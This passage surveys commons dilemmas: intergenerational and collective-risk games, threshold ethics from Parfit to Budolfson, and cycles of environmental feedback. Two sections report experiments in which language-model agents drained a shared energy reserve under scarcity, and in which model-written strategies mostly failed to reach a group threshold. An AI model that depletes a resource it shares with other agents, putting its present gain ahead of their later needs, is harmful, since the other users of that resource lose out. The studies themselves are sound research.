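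Even patient players may defect if they don't trust each other to cooperate. In a two-player game from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), the environment is in good condition next round if both players cooperate now, and degraded if either defects. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up 1 point, and the partner gains 3 points in a good environment but only 1 in a degraded one. A player who defects once saves 1 point now but, if both players then cooperate, receives 1 point instead of 3 in the next round. Defecting is therefore a mistake if the discount factor is above 0.5. But if the partner always defects, the environment stays degraded whatever the player does, so the player does better by defecting too, which makes the game a kind of stag hunt.

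Learning agents can get stuck at the bad outcome. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes a similar game in which the environment recovers from collapse only by chance. Agents that care enough about the future can keep cooperating once they have started, but after a collapse they may keep defecting almost all the time. Occasionally trying random actions helps them escape, but doing so too often undermines cooperation.

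### When the people who pay are not there yet

In the cases so far, the agents who deplete a resource also suffer the consequences. If later generations suffer them instead, a group can overuse a resource without any conflict among its own members.

Hauser and colleagues devised the intergenerational goods game in 2014 to study this case. Groups of strangers use the same pool one after another, and each group decides how much to leave for the next. The pool in such games usually declines from one generation to the next unless the players can vote or punish, according to Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*.

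Chang and colleagues used a version with a pool of 100 points, from which five players could each take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled completely for the next group. Otherwise it refilled to only 70% of its previous size, and once it fell below 10 points, it was worth nothing.

Considered alone, the first group faces no dilemma, because its members earn 20 points each if they all take the maximum and 10 each if they all hold back. If every group empties the pool, successive groups get 100, 70, 49 points and so on, whereas each group gets 50 if they all hold back. Restraint yields more in total only from the sixth generation on. The game becomes a dilemma if the players do not know which generation they belong to and the sequence is long enough, because each player can then expect to earn more if every generation holds back.

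These rules also suggest why voting helps. If four players take 10 and one takes 20, the group takes 60 and the pool shrinks, so one greedy player can undo the restraint of the other four. If everyone instead proposes an amount and all must take the middle one, proposals of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 mean that everyone takes 10 and the pool survives. Players who would cooperate only if others did can also propose 10 without fear of being exploited.

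Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people take less if they may have to use the pool again. They recruited 430 students in Singapore and told half of the groups that there was a 50% chance they would inherit their own pool. In a game with a single decision, 46% of the players in these groups took 10 points or less, compared with 36% of the others. The difference did little to preserve the pools, as all but one of the 86 groups took too much.

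The monetary stake was small. If shares of 10 fell to 7 in the next generation, a player with an even chance of inheriting would lose 1.5 points on average, far less than the 10 points gained by taking 20 instead of 10. It is perhaps surprising that the stake had any effect.

The effect also depended on background noise. The stake reduced what groups took when the room was silent or nature sounds were playing, but increased it when players heard the chatter of a busy café. Chang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatter makes people feel part of a large crowd and so less confident that the pool will last.

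Players then completed a five-round version and saw the group's running total after each round. Only 8% took 10 points or less over the five rounds. Watching the pool shrink may have discouraged restraint, but this version always came second, so experience of the first game could also explain the change. Every group was in fact the first generation, so the experiment shows how people treat their successors but not how successors respond to a pool that others have run down.

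### Inherited goods among microbes

Later users can also benefit from what they inherit. In Brown and Taddei's model of durable public goods, a group of defectors can do better than a group of cooperators if the defectors inherit more of the good. Brown and Taddei point out that if the good lasts long enough, a defector does no immediate harm to its own group and cheats only later generations.

How long the good lasts can even determine which game the organisms are playing. In one of their examples, the payoff to cooperators minus the payoff to defectors is

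−0.5 + 0.4e,

where e is the amount of the good. Cooperators do better only if e is above 1.25. A population made up entirely of cooperators maintains an amount equal to the production rate divided by the decay rate. If the two rates are equal, this amount is 1, so defectors can always invade and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the good decays less than 80% as fast as cooperators produce it, the amount exceeds 1.25 and established cooperators can resist invasion. Nothing about the organisms has changed, only how long their product lasts.

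Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a large inheritance can help cooperators temporarily. If e starts well above 1.25, they spread for a while and may almost eliminate the defectors. But they can't produce enough to keep e that high, so it falls and the defectors return. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity in growing Pseudomonas putida metapopulations* also reports a temporary rise in cooperation, in an experiment with bacteria that release siderophores. It attributes much of the result to the way the good accumulates and to its benefit leveling off.

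### An energy reserve shared by language-model agents

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language-model agents preserve a resource that they will need again. In earlier work with a simulated fishery called GovSim, most groups of such agents failed to do so. The new experiment was designed to show when depletion begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

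Four agents played households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each household had a demand of 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per night, 3 of which it could do without, and a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, which it could put in its own battery or in a shared reserve. The surplus was 2.75 kWh less than each household's demand, or 11 kWh less for the group, and households could draw the difference from the reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled by the logistic rule. It started at 30 kWh, the level at which it refilled fastest.

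In each round, an agent chose how much to store, how much to contribute, how much to request and how much demand to switch off. If total requests exceeded the reserve, everyone received the same fraction of their request and had to buy the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use also wore down the reserve's capacity. Agents were told to maintain their own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. They were also told that draining the reserve would harm everyone, but they were not asked to preserve it. They could not communicate or see what the others had done, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

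The researchers kept the group's demand at 11 kWh and changed how fast the reserve refilled. They measured the *reserve gap*, which is how far the reserve was below half of its capacity at the end of each round, as a proportion of that level and averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means that it never fell below half, and a gap of 1 that it was always empty. Each figure is the mean of ten runs with four copies of the same model:

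| | Abundance | Balance | Scarcity | Greater scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand divided by peak regrowth** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| **Peak regrowth per round (kWh)** | 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 |
| **Gap, GPT-5.4-mini** | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| **Gap, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite** | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| **Gap, Grok-4.3** | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed, and overused it when it could not. In the scarcest condition, the average reserve fell below half of its capacity between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents effectively emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. More than 93% of the electricity the agents had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run.

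The agents could have preserved the reserve with a small sacrifice. In the scarcest condition, demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh, so each agent needed to switch off roughly half a kWh per night of the 3 kWh it could do without.

The gaps were even larger, ranging from 0.63 to 0.72, when the reserve refilled quickly but demand was still 1.2 times the peak, so slow regrowth was not the cause. At a higher reasoning effort setting, Gemini's gap in the scarcest condition fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly.

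To find out what the agents could have achieved, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks. In the social-planner benchmark, one rule for all four households maximises the discounted value of the whole group's service. In the open-access benchmark, each household maximises the value of its own service, given what the others do. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve gap was 0 in both, at every level of scarcity in the table. Under open access, it depended heavily on the discount factor:

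| Discount factor | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap under scarcity** | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 |
| **Gap under greater scarcity** | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 |

The gaps of the three models match those of selfish households with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, which protect their present service at the expense of their later service. Equally selfish but slightly more patient households would have preserved the reserve, so self-interest alone does not explain the depletion.

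Patience is much more effective here than in the great fish war, probably because a household can't request more than it needs that night. What one household saves is therefore fairly safe from the others, whereas in the fish war every user takes a share of whatever is there.

The same pattern could come from poor planning, failure to coordinate or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, so the comparison does not show that the models have a discount factor of 0.9. The instructions may have encouraged a misunderstanding by telling agents to expect "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". This is true when the reserve is more than half full, but below that level a logistic stock refills more slowly as it empties, and all of the depletion happened below that level. Agents saw the expected inflow for the current round, but their instructions included no record of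 earlier rounds that could have helped them notice the decline. Giving a single agent the whole reserve would help to separate these explanations, because failure to coordinate could not explain why an agent drained a reserve it did not share.

Whether draining the reserve hurts a group also depends on the length of the run. In the benchmarks, a kWh bought from the grid counts as a loss of 1 and a kWh switched off as a loss of 0.5. In the scarcest condition, a group that held the reserve steady for 24 rounds would have lost roughly 20. GPT's groups bought an average of 16.8 kWh from the grid, so unless they also switched off a good deal of demand, they may have lost no more in that time by draining the reserve than they would have by saving it. Gemini's groups bought 39.7 kWh and Grok's 28.4, so they lost more than they would have by saving it. In a longer run, the losses would have grown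 for all three, because an empty reserve does not refill unless agents contribute to it.

The benchmarks are also approximate. They cover only households that contribute, request and switch off fixed fractions, and the search for an equilibrium stopped once it found no change that would gain any household more than about 5%.

The experiment tested three models, two of them small members of their model families, with one set of instructions. Every group had four copies of the same model in identical roles, so the results may not carry over to groups in which different models, or households with different needs, share a reserve. The agents also could not talk to each other, and talking was what most improved people's results in the laboratory commons.

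## How thresholds change the cost of a single act

If crews keep taking 7.5 fish a year from the logistic stock in the previous section, the stock recovers from losses as long as it stays above 25, but dies out if it falls below that level. A stock of 25 is therefore a *threshold*, a level of the state beyond which damage is sudden, large or irreversible. Bacteria also cross a threshold when they change the pH of their medium so much that they die out.

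Thresholds divide the cost of similar acts very unevenly. If a lake absorbs 999 units of waste without harm but the thousandth kills fish worth 1,000, the average cost per unit is 1, even though the thousandth unit causes all the damage. A factory owner about to dump one unit can reason that it will almost certainly make no difference, but the fish die if every owner acts on that reasoning.

### The argument that one act makes no difference

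The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current in a thousand machines, each attached to a victim. Together they cause severe pain, but no victim can feel the difference that one press makes. The torturers could defend themselves like this:

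1. An act can be wrong because of its effects on other people only if it makes someone worse off.
2. Someone's pain gets worse only if that person could notice the difference.
3. No victim could notice the difference that a single press makes.
4. So no press is wrong because of its effects on the victims.

Parfit thought the conclusion absurd and attacked the second premise, arguing that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If no press made the pain worse, the pain after each press would be no worse than before it, and after a thousand presses the victims would end the day in no more pain than they began it.

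He also offered a reply for people who accept the second premise. Even if no single press hurts anyone, he argued, a press can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great suffering. The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, that this leaves unclear who belongs to the group, since it doesn't explain why someone whose press makes no difference to the pain should count among the people who cause it.

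Many environmental cases don't need either reply, because the harm is real but spread across many people. Parfit describes commuters who can drive or take the bus. Each extra car might delay a hundred people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Each person's delay seems trivial, but the total in both cases is 33 minutes, which may be much more than the driver saves.

### Kagan's reply: multiply the harm by its chance

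Thresholds need a different treatment because most acts below a threshold do no harm, even added together. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that depends on a small lake. Taking one extra fish seems to make no difference to whether the stock can replace itself, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the stock crashes. Kagan argues that one of these fish must trigger the crash. Nobody knows which fish it will be, so each villager should multiply the harm of a crash by the chance of causing it.

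If every 1,000th unit of waste does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of dumping one unit is

1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1.

The size of the step doesn't change the expected harm of a single unit. If every Tth unit does T units of harm, each unit has a 1/T chance of triggering that harm, so its expected harm is 1/T × T = 1.

Kagan shows that the order in which the factories dump their units is irrelevant, so the blame doesn't fall only on the one that dumps the 1,000th. Suppose they dump 1,500 units in all. If any one of them had held back a unit, the total would have been 1,499 and the same fish would have died. This is true even of the factory that dumped the 1,000th unit, because the next unit would have taken its place. If the total is exactly 2,000, however, holding back any one unit would have prevented the second die-off. A unit therefore makes a difference only if the total is an exact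 multiple of 1,000. Someone who has no idea what the total will be should put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000.

Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. If a factory knew for certain that the others would dump 1,499 units, it would know that one more unit would do no harm.

This calculation does not work for the torturers if one press has no chance of making a noticeable difference. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. If a victim is asked "are you in pain?" after every press, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end. It must therefore change after some press, and that press has made a noticeable difference.

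### Must there be a sharp step?

Nefsky (2016) disagrees, restating in *Featured Philosop-her* the view that some acts have no chance of making a difference. One of her cases is overfishing where there is no precise point at which the stock loses its ability to recover. This raises the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

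In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied to the overfishing case. He argues that either many acts each do a little harm or a few acts trigger a lot of it, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false.

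Nefsky's objection applies to a real environment only if the harm itself has no sharp steps, which is hard to believe of a fishery. We may not be able to say exactly when a stock becomes "unable to recover", but we can count how many fish people catch in later years. If taking several dozen extra fish lowers that number, then taking some particular one of them must lower it, even though nobody can identify that fish in advance because weather and luck help determine which one it is.

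The objection is stronger when the harm is an experience. One of Kagan's examples is a sky darkened by particles from thousands of factories, where removing a single particle might not change how the sky looks to anyone. In our lake example, a swimmer's displeasure at cloudy water is this kind of harm, while the factories' losses are more like the fishery case.

### Buffers

Even a sharp threshold may be so far away that one act has almost no chance of crossing it. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, illustrates this with a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Because his sales never come close to 18,001, the chance that buying one shirt triggers the extra 5,000 is far below 1 in 5,000. It would have to be about 1 in 5,000 for one purchase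 to lead him to print about one more shirt on average, as Kagan's reasoning implies.

Budolfson argues that supply chains for meat and electricity contain similar buffers. Even small buffers are enough for his argument if they are reliable. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the average effect of many acts as the expected effect of one more, because this ignores what we know about how far away the threshold is.

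The same information can also make an act look much worse than average. Return to the lake where the 1,000th unit does 1,000 units of harm, and suppose that this is the only threshold. One more unit is decisive only if the other factories dump exactly 999. If their total varies around its expected value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the results are roughly:

| Expected total from the others | 900 | 950 | 1,000 |
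|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that one more unit is decisive** | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| **Expected harm of that unit** | 0.0001 | 1 | 20 |

Kagan's figure of 1 happens to be correct for the case in the middle column. The expected harm is negligible with a buffer of 100 units, but twenty times Kagan's figure with no buffer.

So Kagan's answer suits an environment with many thresholds, whose users can't tell how close they are to the next one, while Budolfson's suits one with reliable slack that its users know about, especially if the slack renews itself. The T-shirt seller gets rid of his unsold shirts every month and starts again with a full buffer, but a lake that retains its waste has a little less room after each unit added.

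In a lake like that, adding one unit less may only postpone the collapse. If the factories add 1,000 units a year, the delay is a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Budolfson has argued similarly about climate change, as Nefsky reports in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, that if one car trip pushes emissions over a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later anyway.

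Nefsky finds one exception, in which global emissions peak and then decline, and the peak only just reaches a threshold. No later emissions would then replace those from the missing trip, so skipping it would have prevented the harm. She thinks this is possible but highly unlikely. She rejects the philosopher John Broome's reply that a tiny delay could alter the path of a storm because the atmosphere is chaotic. Such a change is as likely to make things better as worse, so it adds nothing to the expected harm.

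But a delay has some value if the damage is ongoing. If a dead lake costs its users 1,000 a year, keeping the lake alive for nine more hours is worth about 1, the same as the average harm. This seems a good reason to count the delay when the losses are fish or money. For other kinds of harm, the torturers' second premise is still in dispute, because Nefsky doubts that an imperceptible change in a harmful process has to make a moral difference.

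### The collective-risk game

Expected harm measures an act's total harm to everyone. It doesn't predict what selfish agents will do, since each bears only its own share. A threshold can also make cooperation easier. If a group knows exactly how much it must contribute to avoid a disaster, and each member expects the others to do their part, each member's contribution determines whether the group avoids it.

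Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a game they called a collective-risk social dilemma. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Players in groups of six received €40 each and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept what they had left. If the group fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

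A fair share of the target was €20, or €2 per round, so a player in a successful group that shared the cost equally kept €20. A player in a group where nobody contributed could expect to keep:

| Chance of loss | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average amount kept if nobody contributes** | €36 | €20 | €4 |

On average payoffs alone, reaching the target was worthwhile only when the chance of loss was 90%, and even then only about half of the groups managed it. Higher risk increased contributions, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the most expensive way to fail. At 90% risk, a group that stopped at €118 would have kept about €2 per player on average, half of what each player could expect if no one contributed.

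A player's best choice here depends on what the others contribute, unlike on the two-factory lake, where each factory does better by dumping whatever its neighbour does. If the other five players have put in €100, the sixth does better to contribute €20 and keep €20 than to contribute €18, miss the target and keep €2.20 on average. But if the others have put in very little, the sixth can't reach the target alone and does better to save the money. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt, except that players are also tempted to give less and hope that others will make up the difference.

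Players' choices depend heavily on what they expect of one another, so communication should help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which groups did better when players could communicate how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped the more cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but it didn't change the behaviour of committed free-riders.

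### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players in the collective-risk game know the target, but real thresholds are harder to locate. To see why this matters, suppose five factories must remove enough waste from their lake to stop it from collapsing. Removing a unit costs 1, each factory can remove up to 4 units, and a collapse costs each factory 6.

If they know that they must remove 10 units, each can remove 2. A factory that removes one unit less saves 1 but causes the collapse and loses 6, so nobody has a reason to cheat. (It is also an equilibrium for nobody to remove anything, because no factory can remove 10 units alone.)

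Now suppose the factories are unsure how bad a collapse would be. It might lower each factory's payoff by 2 or by 10, with equal probability. The average loss is still 6, so a factory that maximizes its average payoff behaves as before.

Suppose instead that the factories know the loss but not the threshold, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 15, so its average is still 10. Removing one more unit lowers the chance of collapse by at most 1/11. That reduction is worth at most 6/11, or about 0.55, to the factory that removes the unit, which is less than the 1 it pays to do so. Each factory therefore does best by removing nothing, whatever the others do. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because each factory loses 6 if they all remove nothing but would lose only 3 if each removed 3 units, which would keep the lake safe.

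| What the factories know | Value of a decisive unit to one factory | Value to all five |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 10 | 6 | 30 |
| It is between 8 and 12 | 1.2 | 6 |
| It is between 5 and 15 | 0.55 | 2.7 |

With the narrower range, removing a unit is worth more to a factory than its cost of 1, so the factories can still sustain cooperation by removing 12 units in all. Cooperation fails once the threshold has more than six equally likely positions, because removing a unit is then worth less than 1 to the factory that does it.

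In laboratory tests in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but not when they were unsure where the threshold lay. In 2014 they reported that groups often avoided disaster when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost never when it was wide, with a marked change in behaviour at a dividing line between the two. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments.

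In theory, a very uncertain threshold gives a selfish agent the same incentive as gradual damage, because each unit contributed lowers the expected loss by a small, steady amount. But in the experiments, people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. The prospect of a catastrophe may influence them in ways that average payoffs don't capture.

A threshold at a known point and damage that grows gradually are two extremes. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analysed risks that fall along any curve as total contributions rise. They found that the shape of the curve can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible. In the factory example, the effect of one factory's choice depends on how steeply the risk falls at the group's current level of contributions.

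### Keeping a resource on the safe side

In a simulation, Chen and Perc (2014, *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility*) found that making cooperation more productive does not always help when a resource is at risk of collapse. Players on a grid belonged to overlapping groups of five, each with a common pool. In every round, each member could draw up to 10 units from the pool, and each cooperator gave up 1 unit to add a larger amount to it. Players tended to copy neighbours who earned more.

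The pools soon emptied when each cooperator added only 1 unit. Cooperators took over when each added 10, but defectors spread again when each added 20. This is partly because five members who draw 10 units each remove 50 in total. If each cooperator adds 10, all five must cooperate or the pool shrinks. If each adds 20, three cooperators add enough to support two defectors. The result depends on cooperators forming clusters on the grid, and Chen and Perc warn that it may not hold in a population where everyone mixes.

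Inspections and fines can also keep users within a limit, provided that the limit is safe. Sarkar (2023), in *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, modelled a fishery that collapses when people harvest too intensively. Users who obey the rules together take fish at a rate equal to half of the stock per period. Those who break the rules take 70% more, but risk a fine. Sarkar varied the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection) and the rate at which a small stock grows:

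| Growth rate | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | everyone obeys, but the fish die out |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | obedience and the stock rise and fall in cycles |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | everyone obeys and the stock survives |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | everyone breaks the rules, but the stock survives |

In the first case, the fishery fails despite perfect enforcement because the permitted harvest is faster than the stock can grow. In the last, the stock grows fast enough to survive widespread cheating, though it stays much smaller than if everyone had obeyed. A manager therefore needs to know roughly where the threshold is before deciding how strictly to enforce a rule.

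### Language-model agents and a known threshold

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified collective-risk game as one of three tests of how language models behave in large groups. In each of 20 rounds, each player could contribute 1 point or keep it. If at least half of the group contributed, every member received 2 points. Players could not communicate and saw only how many others had contributed in the previous round.

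The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for the game in words and then turn it into a program, rather than choose an action each round. Each model wrote 512 strategies under prompts to serve the group ("Collective") and 512 under prompts to serve the player ("Selfish").

The Collective strategies contributed too much. In a group of four, the total payoff is 10 points if exactly two players contribute, but 8 if all four do. Across every possible history of a short four-player game, GPT's Collective strategies contributed 91% of the time, Claude's 79% and Gemini's 70%. The Selfish strategies contributed between 19% and 24%. Groups therefore did best when they contained roughly equal numbers of Collective and Selfish strategies.

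The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and attitude of others who earned more. They measured the group's total payoff on a scale from 0%, the worst possible result, to 100%, the best:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Users with Collective strategies at the end** | 18% | 9% |
| **Payoff at the end** | 57% | 23% |
| **Payoff if nobody ever contributes** | 14% | 24% |

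The last row, which follows from the rules of the game, shows that the large groups ended up no better off than if nobody had contributed. Contributors mostly wasted their points because too few others joined them.

Imitation favours free-riders here because, within any group, a player who keeps the point always earns 1 more than a player who contributes. Group size also affects the chance that a contribution is decisive. If every other player contributes half the time, one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches its target in 38% of rounds in a group of four, but in only 10% in a group of 64. A contributor gives up 1 point, and the contribution is worth an average of 0.75 points in the small group and 0.2 in the large one. The players know the threshold but not how many others will contribute, and this weakens the incentive to contribute much as an uncertain threshold does.

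These were small models run at low reasoning effort, and their strategies could respond to events in a game but could not be rewritten during it. The players also had no way to agree on who should contribute. In a game where only half of the group needs to contribute, taking turns would have given everyone the best possible result.

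## When the state of the environment changes the incentives

Depletion often makes everyone poorer without changing which choice is best for each individual. On the two-factory lake, a factory gets 1 more from dumping than from treating, whether the water is clean or filthy. In other environments, the best choice can change with the state of the environment. Parents have less reason to vaccinate their children when a disease is rare, but if enough of them stop, an outbreak gives them a strong reason to start again. Fishing hard is profitable when fish are plentiful but loses money when they are scarce. Researchers use the term *environmental feedback* for cases where behaviour changes the state of the environment and that state changes which behaviour is best for the individual.

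In Brown and Taddei's model of a durable good, a healthy environment favoured cooperation. In vaccination and fishing, cooperation instead benefits the individual when conditions are bad and stops doing so once they improve.

### How a strategy spreads

To follow such a loop we need a rule for how behaviour changes. Evolutionary game theorists often use *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average. If x is the share of cooperators and everyone else defects, the rule is

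dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff to cooperators − payoff to defectors),

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike.

Suppose agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3. The share of cooperators then falls at 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.375 per unit of time, and it continues towards zero.

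The rule suits microbes that reproduce faster when they do well and people who copy whoever is doing well. Neither group looks ahead, unlike the users in the great fish war, who weighed next year's stock against this year's catch.

### Plenty, defection, ruin and recovery

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, joined this rule to an equation for the environment. Let n be the state of the environment, from 0 (ruined) to 1 (rich). In their main example, the rich environment has the payoffs above, and the ruined one has the same payoffs with the two rows swapped:

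| | Rich, partner cooperates | Rich, partner defects | Ruined, partner cooperates | Ruined, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Between the extremes, each payoff is a blend of the two, weighted by n. Cooperators then earn (1 + x)(1 − 2n) more than defectors, which is positive when n is below ½ and negative when it is above. So the agents face a social dilemma only in the richer half of the range. The two coupled equations are

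1. ε × dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n), and
2. dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x)).

A small ε means that behaviour changes quickly compared with the environment. The number θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the environment divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it. If θ = 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

Weitz and colleagues proved that a certain combination of x and n stays constant over time, so we can calculate the turning points of a cycle without simulating it. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 2, a population that starts with 70% cooperators in an environment at 0.3 passes through these points again and again:

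| Turning point | Cooperators | Environment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | 33% | 0.27 | Cooperation pays, so it spreads and the environment improves |
| Recovery | 95% | 0.50 | The environment is now good enough for defection to pay |
| Plenty | 33% | 0.73 | Too few cooperators are left, so the environment declines |
| Decline | 1% | 0.50 | Cooperation pays again, but the few cooperators need time to spread |

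The cycle never dies out, and its size depends on the starting point. If 90% of agents cooperate at first and the environment starts at 0.01, the environment swings between about 0.01 and 0.99.

The swapped payoffs simplify the mathematics but are hardly realistic, since two cooperators earn more in a ruined environment (5) than in a rich one (3). Weitz and colleagues therefore also analysed payoffs without this symmetry, under which the cycle either grows or dies away.

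### Gold rushes and environmental movements

Which of these happens depends on four incentives, which Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) named in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. The incentive to *lead a gold rush* is what an agent gains by defecting in a rich environment while everyone else cooperates. The incentive to *follow a gold rush* is what it gains by defecting there when everyone else already defects. The incentive to *lead an environmental movement* is what an agent gains by cooperating in a ruined environment while everyone else defects, and the incentive to *follow* one is what it gains by cooperating there when everyone else already cooperates.

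In the model of Weitz and colleagues, if all four are positive, the cycle grows when the two incentives to follow, multiplied together, exceed the two incentives to lead. Two of their numerical examples lie on either side of this line:

| Incentive | Symmetric example | Growing cycle | Dying cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead a gold rush | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Follow a gold rush | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lead an environmental movement | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
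| Follow an environmental movement | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Product for leading** | 2 | 0.125 | 2.85 |
| **Product for following** | 2 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

When agents have strong incentives to follow a change in behaviour, the change speeds up as it spreads and overshoots. In the growing cycle, the population stays longer near each extreme each time, and each collapse is worse than the last. In the dying cycle, the population settles with a third of its members cooperating and the environment at about 0.4.

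All this assumes that cooperation has a higher payoff than defection in a ruined environment. If defection has the higher payoff there too, or if cooperation does better only when enough others cooperate, the environment ends up permanently ruined. In the second case, this happens even if everyone starts out cooperating in a poor environment. Their cooperation restores the environment, but defection then spreads until the environment collapses again, and no one can gain by being the first to return to cooperation.

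Cooperation may also be the better choice in a ruined environment only while the share of cooperators is low enough. In one example, defectors do damage five times as fast as cooperators repair it, so the environment needs 83% cooperators to recover. The payoffs in the ruined state sustain only 75%, so it stays ruined. If the payoff there to a cooperator who meets a defector rises from 4 to 9, the ruined state can sustain 89%. The environment then recovers to about 0.2, where defection is attractive enough to bring cooperation back down to 83%.

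Weitz and colleagues conclude that people who want to avert ruin should reward those who cooperate in a bad environment while others defect. In their model, such rewards are necessary but not always sufficient.

### Why the speed of the environment matters

Weitz and colleagues found that the relative speeds of behavioural and environmental change don't affect whether the cycle persists, while Tilman and colleagues found that they usually do. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how the environment changes on its own. In Weitz and colleagues' 2016 model, it changes only in response to behaviour. It improves until it is perfect if more than a third of the population keeps cooperating, and declines until nothing is left if less than a third does. Real fish stocks regrow and pollution decays, so the environment settles at a level that depends on the population's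 behaviour.

For pollution that decays, Tilman and colleagues use an equation of the form

dn/dt = v(x − n),

where n is the quality of the environment and v is its speed relative to that of behaviour. Quality moves towards the share of low emitters, x, and stops when it gets there. This damps the swings. If the environment responds quickly, a wave of defection spoils its own rewards before it has gone far, whereas a slow environment stays attractive long after defectors have become too numerous.

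In one example, the incentives to lead and follow a gold rush are 2 and 1, and the incentives to lead and follow an environmental movement are 1 and 3. The product of the two incentives to follow (3) is larger than the product of the two incentives to lead (2), so a cycle is possible. According to the equations, the cycle persists only if v is below about 0.065. Above that value, the population settles at roughly 58% low emitters.

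Quick feedback is stabilising in other models too. Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, describe a public goods game in which an organiser adjusts the rewards for contributing as contributions change. Cooperation lasts only if the organiser adjusts them fast enough. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), each place has its own resource, and oscillations also stop when the resource updates quickly.

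### A fishery that never cycles

In the fishery that Tilman and colleagues studied, boats fish either hard or lightly, and the profit from extra effort depends on the stock. With the numbers used earlier for Gordon's fishery, extra effort makes money when there are more than 20 fish and loses money when there are fewer. One might expect this to cause boom and bust, with hard fishing spreading until the stock crashes and light fishing then spreading until it recovers.

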